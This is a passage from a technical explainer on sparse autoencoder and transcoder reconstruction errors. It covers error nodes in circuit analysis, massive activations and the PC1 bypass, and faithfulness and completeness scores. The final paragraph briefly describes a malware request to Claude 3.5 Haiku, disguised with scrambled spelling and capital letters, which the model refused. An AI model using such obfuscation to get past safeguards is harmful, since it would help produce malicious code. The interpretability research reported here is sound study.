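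This limits what adding directions can achieve. Suppose an SAE misses 20% of the variance, half of it linear and half nonlinear. A larger SAE might cut the linear part to 4% and the total to 14%, but if the nonlinear part stays constant, the total can't fall below 10%. Engels and colleagues also fitted a curve to the total error, which leveled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error may remain even in very large SAEs. Both predictions extrapolate beyond the SAE sizes that anyone had trained.

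The makeup of the nonlinear error is less clear. Engels and colleagues suspect that it contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. When they trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for the nonlinear error missed 59% of the variance, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its directions were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and there is reason to expect some missing features in the nonlinear error too. When a network stores more features than an activation has dimensions, their directions overlap, and no matrix can fully separate a missing feature from the others.

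The nonlinear error isn't harmless noise either. Adding either part back to the reconstruction lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. The first kept the SAE's directions but used a better search to choose the weights for each activation. This reduced the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The second tried to predict the error from SAEs on earlier parts of the network and accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

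*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that even an SAE that is optimal for its training objective can leave a feature in the error if the feature varies widely while the learned directions are inactive. But if a feature such as "labrador" is present only when "dog" is, an optimal SAE with a "dog" direction must mix some of "labrador" into it, which reduces the error but makes "dog" a less accurate name for the direction.

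### Training on a single subject

An SAE with a fixed number of directions can cover a narrow subject more fully than it can cover text in general. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (50 million tokens). They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, a set of general SAEs for the same models.

The medical SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity and also recovered more of the loss. Their directions included "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations". The Gemma Scope examples that responded to medical text included directions for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

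The remaining error was harder to predict linearly, as one would expect if the medical SAEs had learned directions that the general ones lacked. O'Neill and colleagues describe this error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. But they also report that the nonlinear error was a larger share of the activations' variance, which is hard to reconcile with its being smaller. The gain in explained variance may therefore have come entirely from reducing the linear part of the error.

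Most of the training text was exam questions in a uniform format, so the advantage may be smaller on doctors' notes or medical articles. The specialized SAEs would also probably do worse than general ones on other subjects. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, for example, SAEs trained on web text missed structure in computer code, most clearly in directions that responded to whitespace.

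Koriagin and colleagues' method from the previous section is a compromise, since it adds directions for one subject to a general SAE.

### When one direction dominates the total

An SAE can leave almost no variance unexplained and still miss a third of nearly everything the activation contains, because some enormous entries can account for most of the variance. These entries, called massive activations, appear at certain tokens, often the first one in a text, and are mostly unrelated to what the text is about. They draw the model's attention to those tokens, which researchers call attention sinks.

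Massive activations make one direction vary far more than all the others. Delisle and Tan call it PC1, short for first principal component, and call the variance outside it content variance. In the nine models, PC1 held between 69% and 99.9% of the total. If w is PC1's share, then

total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share of PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of content)

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. That gives a simple correction:

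unexplained share of content ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the total variance, and the content accounts for the other 0.112%. The SAE explains 99.963% of the total variance, leaving an error of 0.037%. Almost all of this error is in the content, so the SAE fails to explain about 33% of the content variance.

To fix the problem, Delisle and Tan remove PC1 from each activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add PC1 back to the reconstruction before it goes to the next layer. They call this a bypass. The table compares ordinary SAEs with bypass SAEs for five of the nine models.

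| | GPT-2 | Pythia-6.9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of variance | 96.9% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 69.3% |
| Total unexplained | 0.44% | 1.28% | 0.83% | 0.04% | 6.67% |
| Content unexplained | 14.1% | 28.4% | 25.5% | 33.0% | 21.7% |
| Content unexplained, bypass | 13.7% | 27.8% | 24.3% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| Rise in loss | 0.081 | 0.238 | 0.089 | 0.115 | 0.080 |
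| Rise in loss, bypass | 0.074 | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.078 |

Qwen's SAE looks the best of the five by total unexplained variance and Gemma's looks the worst, but Gemma's does better than Qwen's when PC1 is excluded. Neither measure predicts the rise in loss well. For example, Qwen's SAE leaves more of the variance outside PC1 unexplained than Pythia's does, but raises the loss by only half as much.

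The bypass helped Qwen a lot and the other models only a little. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the ordinary SAE's 64 active directions overlapped with PC1, which left almost none for the content. The bypass frees those directions. The one extra number it passes along per token doesn't explain the gain for Qwen, since a version with 63 directions plus PC1 kept 99.4% of the improvement.

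The bypass also changes which directions appear important. Suppose PC1 is (1, 0) and the activation is (100, 0). An SAE can rebuild it from (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with a weight of 100, because the second coordinates cancel. Deleting the second direction leaves about (50, 87), so the second coordinate, which was zero, is now large. Such a deletion can do great damage even if neither direction corresponds to a meaningful feature.

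Infinitely many pairs would work equally well, so each training run can produce different ones. Among the 50 Qwen directions whose removal hurt the model most, only 6% had a close match in another run, compared with 99.5% with the bypass.

This problem affects some published SAEs much more than others. The unexplained share of content was typically about 99 times the unexplained share of the total for Qwen Scope and 2.1 times for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Engels and colleagues used the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, so the problem probably had little effect on their results.

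Image encoders can have the same problem. SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on vectors from a middle layer of DINOv2 left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34.3% of the content variance.

### Error nodes in circuit analysis

Researchers also use SAEs to trace how a model arrives at a particular output. The result is a circuit, a network in which each node is usually one learned direction at one token. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also included a node for each SAE's error. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, the model studied.

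The error node makes the decomposition exact, much like the last term in Steerling-8B. Without it, the circuit would describe a degraded version of the model. The node also lets researchers measure how much of the output depends on what they haven't explained.

One of their tasks was to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where "does" is correct and "do" is not. To measure a node's importance, they gave it the value it would have had if the subject were plural, and estimated how much the model's preference between the two verbs changed. They kept the nodes with large effects and scored the resulting circuit by its faithfulness:

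faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is the average preference for the correct verb when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favors the SAEs, as Marks and colleagues point out, because one error node can contain a whole vector of unexplained information.

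Removing the error nodes of the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, severely disrupted the model. The damage was smaller when the error nodes removed were those of the attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which add to that total. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern with a different method for finding circuits.

### How much of a computation passes through the errors

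Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP blocks of a language model with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the MLP blocks' outputs instead of reconstructing its own input. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Without correction for these errors, the small model's replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers excluded any that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

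To study a single prompt, researchers add the errors back and hold the model's attention patterns fixed. The replacement model then matches the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for that input, because each input has its own errors. The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph, whose arrows show how strongly each node affects later ones. Arrows lead out of error nodes but never into them, so researchers cannot trace where an error came from.

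*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses two scores from this work to measure the role of the errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from errors, weighted by how much each node influences the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths with no error nodes.

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors enter at every step. If each node gets 90% of its influence from non-error nodes, the completeness score is 0.90. But over a five-step path, only 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 of the influence traces back to the prompt.

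| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one for each layer (one prompt) | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer (one prompt) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, one for each layer | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, new design | 0.90 | 0.62 |

*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. The papers used different models, prompts and numbers of active directions, so these figures don't show a trend over time.

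Judging from the first two rows, shorter paths seem to matter as much as smaller errors. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 3.7 steps with a transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. The same rough calculation gives 0.78³·⁷ = 0.40 and 0.80²·³ = 0.60 for these lengths, close to the actual replacement scores. But a short path in the graph may stand for a longer one in the model. The researchers describe a case where a cross-layer transcoder hid a chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark that may have reinforced one another.

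*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction. Despite its name, the score doesn't test whether the transcoders can replace the original parts of the model. To test that, the paper compares the predictions of the whole modified model with those of the original, and finds that the two kinds of measure can diverge.

### Circuits without their error nodes

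A graph with error nodes matches the model exactly on its own prompt, but it may respond differently when someone edits a feature. Error nodes have no inputs, so they keep their old values after the edit, whereas the model's actual errors could change. The bird classifier had a similar problem, because its residual still indicated a red wing after a user had corrected the concept.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same edits in the graph's version of the model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones on the original model.

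High average scores can also hide failures on individual prompts. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a forum post with preliminary results, repeated the verb experiment on Gemma 2 2B and found a circuit of about 1,000 nodes with an average faithfulness of 0.83. But that average included many prompts on which the model barely preferred the correct verb, where the faithfulness formula divides by a number close to zero. The model was confident on a third of the prompts, and average faithfulness on those was 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

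The post proposes that error nodes hold intermediate steps in the computation of later features. One reader suggested instead that later layers malfunction because a reconstruction without its error is unlike any activation they normally receive. Restoring only the linear or only the nonlinear error would help distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers had not yet tried this. They doubted that the reader's explanation was enough, because changing an error node alone could shift the model toward the other verb.

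Marks and colleagues found that removing just a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error node still in place. Removing the error nodes also damaged performance, so the features were necessary for the task but not sufficient. Researchers who omit the errors from an explanation can claim that certain features influenced the output, if experiments on the original model confirm it, but not that those features produced the output by themselves.

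Sometimes researchers can't find even the origin of an important feature. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capital letters, and it refused. The graph included refusal-related features, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what in the request had triggered the refusal.
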